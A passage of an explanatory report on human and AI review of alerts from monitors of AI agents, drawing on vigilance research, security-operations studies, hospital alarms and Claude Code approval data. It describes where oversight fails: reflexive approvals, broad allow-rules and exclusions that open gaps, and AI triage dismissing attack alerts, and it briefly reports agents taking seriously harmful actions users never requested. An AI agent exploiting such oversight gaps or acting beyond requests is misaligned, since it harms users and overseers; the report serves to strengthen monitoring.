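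### Testing reviewers with shadow flags

Owners who test their reviewers on a sample that is half harmful will probably overestimate how well those reviewers catch harmful sessions. If only a tenth of the live alerts were correct, a team that behaved like Fleck and Mitroff's main group would miss almost twice as many harmful sessions as its test suggested, even if nobody was tired or overworked.

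The owners can run a more realistic test with flags from a shadow deployment. They can have experts carefully label one day's flags, then give the same flags to the reviewers in the original order and at the original pace. The reviewers shouldn't know the labels or the precision in advance.

At the 0.80 threshold, one day contains about 80 correct flags. If the reviewers recognise 80% of them, the 95% confidence interval is about nine percentage points either way. Five days of flags would narrow that to about four points, although with only six reviewers, individual habits could make the true uncertainty larger. The owners could also replay the busiest day, which had 910 alerts, to see whether reviewers rush through them or leave some unread.

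*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), which tests ways of presenting an AI agent's actions for approval, recommends that future studies vary how often violations occur. It predicts that when violations are rare, the main risk will be habituation, in which people stop noticing a repeated warning. It also warns that an approval screen hasn't succeeded if it merely leads people to reject everything. A reviewer test should therefore count wrongly confirmed alerts as well as wrongly dismissed ones.

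The prevalence effect can also distort estimates of recall in a shadow deployment, because nearly all of the unflagged sessions that people label are harmless. In the earlier example, labellers found 11 harmful sessions among 2,000 that scored just below the threshold, a prevalence of 0.55%, and the owners estimated 140 misses in that range. If the labellers had overlooked 30% of the harmful sessions, as people did with the rarest tools, the correct estimate would be 200. The owners can measure the labellers' hit rate by adding known harmful sessions to the sample, and then divide the estimated number of misses by that rate.

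### Planted alerts

Adding known cases to the queue can make reviewers better as well as measure them.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for the letter T among Ls. A tenth of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. Adding 50 displays that contained a T and, after students answered, showing them where it was improved detection in the ordinary displays. False alarms stayed below about 2%.

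The benefit depended heavily on what the researchers planted. In another experiment, people looked for both a T and an O. When all the planted targets were one letter, people got no better at finding the other. In a later experiment, one letter made up 80% of the planted targets. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, an increase that could be chance. Eye tracking suggested that the planted targets drew people's gaze towards similar shapes.

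Planted alerts therefore probably won't prepare reviewers for a new kind of harm. They may even draw attention away from it, although Becker and colleagues' results don't show this. The owners should plant a mixture of harms, including the rare ones they care about most. Becker and colleagues think varied examples might help people find other members of the same broad category, such as weapons, but this hasn't been tested.

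Airports already use Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners when they have spotted one. Becker and colleagues cite research that found higher detection rates at airports with the system than at those without it. US performance data are secret, so it is hard to know which settings work best.

Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that short bursts of test cases with common targets and feedback helped people find rare targets but also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting such test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

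Planted alerts also take time to review. At the ratio Becker and colleagues used, the invented service would add 64 planted alerts to its 320 real ones. The team could handle all 384, which is 89% of its capacity, but at the 0.70 threshold the real alerts alone would overload it. Planting a few alerts a day would still measure the hit rate but would probably improve it less. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends this kind of test for people who oversee AI agents, together with a maximum workload per reviewer. If the queue exceeds that maximum, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. These proposals are not based on an experiment.

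### Breaks and slower work

Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest avoided the usual decline. This is direct evidence for breaks in tasks where signals disappear, but resting half the time would halve the team's capacity. Switching reviewers to other useful work might have a similar effect without losing as much of their working time.

Breaks probably do less to prevent the misses that happen because targets are rare. Fleck and Mitroff's program prompted people to rest after every 200 pictures, and they still missed nearly a third of the rarest tools. The experiment had no group without breaks, so we can't tell whether the breaks helped a little.

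Making people slow down hasn't worked well either. Becker and colleagues list several attempts that failed to reduce the prevalence effect, including forcing a delay before each answer, splitting the picture into two parts, and using an eye tracker to show people where they hadn't looked yet. Filming people as they searched improved their detection overall but didn't reduce the prevalence effect.

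Motivation may help more. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people found more rare targets when they were interested in the task for its own sake, or when they received false feedback. False feedback here generally means telling people they missed targets that weren't there. A company that did this to its reviewers would risk losing their trust, and could also make them too quick to report problems. Caruso and colleagues describe a breast-screening experiment in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people report cancer too readily.

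### A second reader

Two people who each recognise 80% of correct alerts would together recognise 96% if their mistakes were independent. Their mistakes usually overlap, though, because subtle cases are hard for both. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which a second reader reduced the prevalence effect and another in which a second reader didn't.

The six reviewers couldn't read every alert twice, since that would take 640 reviews a day and they can do 432. Rereading only the dismissed alerts would save some work. With a hit rate of 80%, the team would dismiss up to 256 alerts a day, including 16 correct ones. It has time to reread 112 of these, so it could start with those the monitor scored highest. But that would use all of its spare time, and new alerts would wait much longer.

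A second reader should decide without seeing the first reader's answer. If the system shows that a colleague has already dismissed the alert, the second reader has an easy reason to agree.

### Comparing alerts with each other

In most search experiments, people report whether a target is present. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* instead asked people to pick the item that looked most like a target, whether or not there was one. In three experiments with about 40 adults each, this greatly reduced the prevalence effect.

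People who always pick an item raise a false alarm on every picture without a target. When other researchers then asked whether the chosen item was a target, the prevalence effect came back. Always picking an item works for deciding where to look, but someone still has to decide whether that item is a target.

A team with more alerts than it can read could do a quick first pass, in which a reviewer sees short summaries of ten alerts, picks the most worrying one and investigates it fully. At a precision of 3%, about a quarter of these groups would contain a correct alert, and only about 3% would contain more than one. At a precision of 25%, each group would contain 2.5 correct alerts on average, so picking one would miss too many.

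Sorting the queue by the monitor's score is a more common approach. It puts more of the real cases at the start of a shift, when reviewers are fresh, but makes them rarer further down the list. If the prevalence effect depends on how many recent alerts were real, reviewers may be most likely to dismiss a correct alert near the end. None of these experiments tested a sorted queue, so the owners would need to compare sorted and shuffled queues themselves, perhaps with planted alerts spread evenly through both.

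### Showing the evidence

Reviewers wrongly dismiss some flagged events because they can't see what makes the action dangerous. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* deals with actions that look harmless alone but complete a forbidden sequence, such as a permitted upload after the agent has read confidential files. Showing reviewers the relevant history accounted for most of the reduction in unsafe approvals. A summary of what the action would lead to was associated with a further reduction and faster decisions, though the size of this extra benefit was uncertain.

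Faster decisions would also let reviewers handle more alerts. If a good summary cut the review time from five minutes to four, the invented team could read 540 alerts a day instead of 432. But reviewers may believe a confident summary that is wrong. The paper therefore proposes linking every claim in a summary to evidence the reviewer can inspect, and testing reviewers with deliberately incorrect summaries. A monitor's owners could include some of these summaries in their planted alerts.

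## Field studies of operators under heavy alert loads

In 2013, attackers stole customers' credit card data from the US retailer Target. A malware detector that Target had installed a few months earlier detected the intrusion. The company's security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who did nothing. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) suggests that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the alarm. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on using AI to sort security alerts, treats the case as an example of a team overwhelmed by noisy alerts.

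The heavy alert load may have caused the team to ignore the alarm, but one incident can't show this, because the team might have ignored the same alarm on a quiet day. Studies of working teams have a similar problem. The busiest teams often also have the least accurate alerts and too few staff, so it is hard to isolate the effect of alert volume.

### Security analysts and the 99% figure

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computer systems for attacks. Of these, 14 agreed that their tools often raise false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts from most intrusion detectors overwhelming. The researchers then interviewed 21 people from seven centres, most for about an hour, and sorted the answers into themes.

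The 99% in the title comes from one lead analyst, who estimated in an interview that 99% of the centre's alarms were false positives but said "we still have to look at them". Survey respondents gave very different numbers. One said that one in every 100 alerts they investigated was a real threat, and another said 50 in every 200.

Most of the 99% were what analysts call benign triggers, where the rule matched exactly what it was written to match but the activity was legitimate. Analysts distinguish these from false alarms, where nothing relevant to security happened. For example, a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java will keep firing at a company that knowingly runs one. Another interviewee had a customer that sold "drop tables", presumably a kind of folding table. Each sale set off an alarm, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data from a database. The team couldn't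 switch the rule off without losing its protection against real attacks that use the command.

A more precise rule can prevent false alarms, but preventing benign triggers usually takes knowledge of the organisation. An AI monitor similarly needs information about what the user asked for. People who label flags from a shadow deployment should therefore record whether each wrong flag was a false alarm or a benign trigger.

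The interviews support the idea that false positives wear analysts down, but they don't show that alert volume made anyone neglect a real attack. Analysts also complained that many alarms came with no useful explanation, and that they didn't know enough about the customer's network to judge them. They might ignore an unexplained alarm even if it came once a week. Alahmadi and colleagues recruited people through senior contacts, mostly in the UK, and relied on participants' accounts of their own work. The researchers didn't compare busy analysts with less busy ones or check whether any dismissed alarms were real.

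### Recent counts

In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) recorded the alerts from one detection tool in a real company network for a week, during which they also simulated an attack. Six rules raised 15,060 alerts, or about 2,150 a day. The company also had other detection tools.

According to *SherAgent* (2026), which describes an AI system for investigating attacks, analysts need 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one high-severity alert. Even at 10 minutes each, the week's 15,060 alerts would take 63 people working full time. But many were probably repeats that an analyst could dismiss together.

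The share of correct alerts depends heavily on what counts as correct. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U, 2026) cites an older measurement from a centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Of these alerts, 0.01% corresponded to successful attacks, 27% to failed attempts, and 49% to benign triggers. Precision was therefore 0.01% if only successful attacks count as correct, and about 27% if failed attempts count too.

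These counts show that nobody could examine every alert individually, but not which alerts the analysts skipped or what they missed as a result.

### Exclusions that stay in place

The maintainers of a noisy detection rule often add an exclusion, which stops the rule from raising alerts for a particular harmless case. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U studied what happens to exclusions in SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many organisations use. One of its rules raises an alert when a program reads the memory of LSASS, a Windows process that handles logins, because attackers do this to steal passwords. In 2021, a maintainer added an exclusion for a standard Windows program after it caused false positives.

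The study covers nine years and 8,234 revisions to rules. For each revision, a program compares three counts before and after the change: the number of exclusion conditions (*E*), the number of values listed inside them (*V*), and the number of conditions that select events in the first place (*S*). It records a new exclusion if

(Δ*E* > 0, or Δ*E* = 0 and Δ*V* > 0) and Δ*S* ≤ 0

The last part leaves out revisions that extend a rule to new events and add an exception for some of those events. Counting the values matters because a method that compares only the structure of the rules would miss the 31% of new exclusions that just added an entry to an existing list, as in the LSASS example.

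Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended up narrower and 37 wider. To check the program's counts, one author labelled 120 revisions by hand. The author could judge 58 of the revisions that the program had counted as new exclusions, and confirmed 48 of them (83%). Another 27 of the 120 were impossible to decide from the rule's text alone.

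Most exclusions were still in place when the study ended, so their full lifespans are unknown. Averaging only the lifespans of those that maintainers had removed would make exclusions look short-lived. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U instead used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial:

share still in place at time *t* = product, over all removal times up to *t*, of (1 − exclusions removed at that time / exclusions still under observation just before it)

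By this estimate, 90% of exclusions last at least a year and 87% at least three years. About half of the removals happened within six months.

Correct exclusions should stay in place, so a long-lived exclusion isn't necessarily a mistake. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U worry, however, that exclusions last because they stop the alerts that would have led someone to reconsider them. Their data fit this explanation but don't test it directly. They also found that maintainers were no quicker to remove exclusions from rules that were the only ones covering an attack technique. That comparison included only 71 such exclusions, of which maintainers had removed eight, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

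Many exclusions could help an attacker, and anyone can read them because the rules are public. Of 5,336 excluded file names and locations, 64% would match a program that had the right name or sat in a folder anyone can write to. One rule ignores everything in the standard Windows folder for installed programs. According to a comment in the rule, users should replace the folder with the specific applications they need, but the exclusion had not changed in three and a half years.

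The study didn't cover attackers or the organisations that use the rules, so it can't show how many attacks the exclusions have hidden. It also doesn't measure the maintainers' workload. Words such as "false positive" or "noisy" appear in the notes for 31% of the new exclusions that could be matched to a note, compared with 3% for unrelated revisions. False positives clearly prompted many exclusions, but a single false positive may have been enough to prompt one.

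The owners of an AI monitor can create the same kind of gap. If the invented service from earlier sections excluded the customer's failing script by name, any other script with that name would escape review. It is safer to return the excluded cases to shadow mode and have someone read a sample every few months. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U also suggest giving each exclusion an expiry or review date.

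Ranking alerts can make some exclusions unnecessary. Uetz and colleagues scored alerts on features such as how rarely a rule fires and how many different rules have fired on the same machine. Across eight datasets, their best combination had an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for sorting by severity. Operators may never read the lowest-ranked alerts, but they are still there if the team has time or needs them for an investigation.

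### Alarms and reminders in hospitals

In 2014, Drew and colleagues published a count of the alarms from bedside monitors in five intensive care units at one US hospital. Over 31 days, the monitors of 461 patients generated 2,558,760 alarms. Of these, 381,560 made a sound and the rest were silent messages. The audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes at each bed.

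The researchers examined 12,671 alarms for irregular heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false. Of 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heartbeat, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. These alarms are much like the security analysts' benign triggers, because the monitor detected a real event but nobody needed to act.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but didn't measure how nurses responded, so their count isn't evidence that nurses neglected any. Staff complaints, such as those about the sepsis alerts that the University of Michigan paused in 2020, are evidence of a burden but don't show which alerts people missed.

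In a 2017 study, Ancker and colleagues measured how 112 primary care clinicians responded to reminders that their software displayed during patient visits, for example about a test that was due. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder in the same visit. If that effect compounds, three extra reminders would cut the likelihood to about a third of its original level (0.7³ = 0.34). The likelihood of acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats.

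This is closer to evidence that a high volume of reminders causes doctors to neglect them, but there are other explanations. Patients with many health problems trigger more reminders, and a doctor may sensibly treat the most urgent problem first. Reminders also tend to repeat when nobody has acted on them. If a patient has already refused a vaccine three times, the fourth reminder is likely to fail however attentive the doctor is.

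The study also found no sign that clinicians became less responsive to newly introduced reminders over time. This is evidence against a general loss of sensitivity, and it suggests that removing repeated reminders for the same patient may help more than reducing the total number. A hospital could test this by randomly assigning some clinicians to a version of the software without repeats.

### Approval rates in Claude Code

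Outside auto mode, Claude Code asks its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of these prompts. In August, it reported 97% and argued that such a high rate suggests many people approve by reflex.

Without labels, an approval rate, like a flag rate, doesn't show whether the decisions were correct. Suppose ten out of 1,000 prompts are for dangerous commands. A careful user might refuse all ten, along with 20 harmless commands that were a waste of time. An inattentive user might refuse 30 prompts at random and would probably approve all ten dangerous commands. Both would approve 97% of the prompts. If nearly all requests are harmless, even a perfect reviewer will approve nearly all of them.

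The controlled test with paid testers is better evidence of inattention, because the researchers knew which commands were dangerous. The approval rates come from real projects, but they don't show how many dangerous commands users approved.

The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Refusals fell by more than half, which could mean that users had become less careful, that newer models made fewer bad requests, or that a different mix of people was using the product.

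Users can also change which prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that automatically allows certain shell commands, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether.

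These rules work like the exclusions in SigmaHQ. A user tired of approving harmless Python scripts may allow all Python scripts, including a later one that deletes data. Auto mode therefore ignores the broadest rules. The rules also bias the approval rate in two directions. They remove routine requests, which should make the remaining prompts riskier, but they also remove many prompts that would have gone to the users least willing to read them.

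Users are much more critical of plans than of permission prompts, and reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work. This shows that they are willing to disagree with the agent when a decision seems worth their attention. A plan comes at a natural pause and covers the whole task, whereas a permission prompt often interrupts the work for approval of one technical step.

However, plans also give people more reasons to say no. A user may reject a safe plan because it solves the wrong problem or they prefer another design, and asking for a new one takes little effort. The 39% therefore doesn't mean people would catch 39% of dangerous commands if they read permission prompts as carefully as plans. Plans may be a good place for human review, but a sensible plan to "clean up the test data" can still lead to a command that deletes the wrong folder.

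### Finding enough reviewers

*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) argues that companies lack the systems and people to monitor their agents. Its example is a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. If a monitor flags one of the agents' decisions, a reviewer has to work out whether it was a defensible judgement or discrimination. A security analyst who is good at sorting alerts may not know enough about lending to do that.

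One paper warns that AI monitoring could repeat the problems of security operations centres, where it says 71% of staff experience burnout. It gives no source for that figure, which wouldn't show that alerts were the cause, since night shifts and staff shortages can also exhaust people.

Harder alerts can require more staff even if the number of alerts stays the same. The invented service allows five minutes per alert, so six reviewers can handle 320 a day. At the 10 to 20 minutes reported in *SherAgent*, the same 320 alerts would require 9 to 18 people, each spending six hours a day on them. If some alerts needed a lawyer or a loan specialist, those experts could become the bottleneck while other reviewers had time to spare. A shadow deployment should therefore record what kind of expertise each alert would require.

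Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring agents more closely when they can do more harm. An agent that summarises meetings needs less attention than one that checks loan applications. This makes better use of scarce reviewers, provided the company reassesses each agent when its job changes. A meeting assistant that gains permission to send emails may need closer monitoring.

### AI as the first reviewer

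Companies can also have an AI model read alerts or requests first and pass only some of them on to people. The case for this is strongest when the human review it replaces is poor. Anthropic compared real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

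Those figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs overall. If each mode had the same number of sessions, and Anthropic's systems had flagged 1,000 with manual approval and 3,000 in auto mode, the percentages would imply 63 harmful sessions with manual approval and 72 in auto mode. Users also choose their mode and may use manual approval for riskier projects. An AI model graded the harm, which adds some uncertainty.

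Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully check every action, and still recommends that they review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The main argument against AI review is that nobody sees the alerts it wrongly dismisses. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,247 security alerts from recorded network data, 225 of them related to an attack. An AI agent could search the surrounding records before dismissing an alert or passing it to an analyst. The researchers tried five common ways of organising the agent's reasoning, all with GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025.

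Even the best of the five agents dismissed 40% of the attack alerts. The agents often treated an empty search result as a sign that nothing was wrong. One agent dismissed 99% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, but 30% when at least one search found something. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse. In one version, the review corrected 16 mistakes but turned 79 correct decisions into errors.

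Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it and a third decides. The third agent can dismiss an alert only if it has positive evidence that the alert is harmless or the investigation is sufficiently complete. This system missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to people.

The result is promising, but the researchers designed the system after studying failures on the same alerts. In addition, all but five of the attack alerts came from two kinds of automated scanning, so the test provides little evidence about subtler attacks. The published rates imply that the system wrongly passed on about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. At that rate, people at a centre with 100,000 alerts a day, ten of them from successful attacks, would still receive about 1,200 harmless alerts a day.

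An AI reviewer can also help without dismissing any alerts. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) spent 14 months in a university's security operations centre, where two of them worked as analysts. They built an AI assistant that collects evidence about an alert, drafts a report and leaves the decision to a person. Other analysts could use it during the last four months. Analysts reused its output in their final report in more than 90% of cases, and the researchers estimate that it saved the most frequent users 30% to 50% of their time.

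That reuse rate is as ambiguous as Claude Code's approval rate, because analysts may have copied good reports or failed to notice bad ones. Banstola and colleagues made checking easier by adding screenshots of the pages where the assistant found its evidence. But use was voluntary, the time savings were based on analysts' own estimates of how long manual work takes, and the study had no control group.

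The table uses an invented service to show when AI screening is worthwhile. It assumes that the AI reads all 320 daily alerts first, that 80 of them are correct, and that the AI performs as well as in the tests by Tsegai and colleagues.

| First reviewer | Alerts people read | Correct alerts among them | Caught if people recognise 80% | Caught if people recognise 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 320 | 80 | 64 | 72 |
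| Best of the five common methods | 48 | 48 | 38 | 43 |
| System with a separate challenger | 80 | 78 | 62 | 70 |

If people recognise 80% of correct alerts with or without AI screening, screening always loses some harmful sessions. It can catch more overall if people do better with a shorter queue that has a higher share of real cases. If they then recognise 90% of correct alerts, the AI has to pass on at least 89% of those alerts (0.8 / 0.9) for the service to catch as many harmful sessions as before. The service could also use the time it saves to lower the monitor's threshold and review more events.

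Before the AI dismisses anything on its own, the service can run it in shadow and compare its decisions with those of the human reviewers. After launch, people can read a random sample of 50 dismissed alerts each day. That sample would contain about six harmful sessions a day with the weaker method, so the problem would soon be obvious, but only about one every two days with the stronger method.
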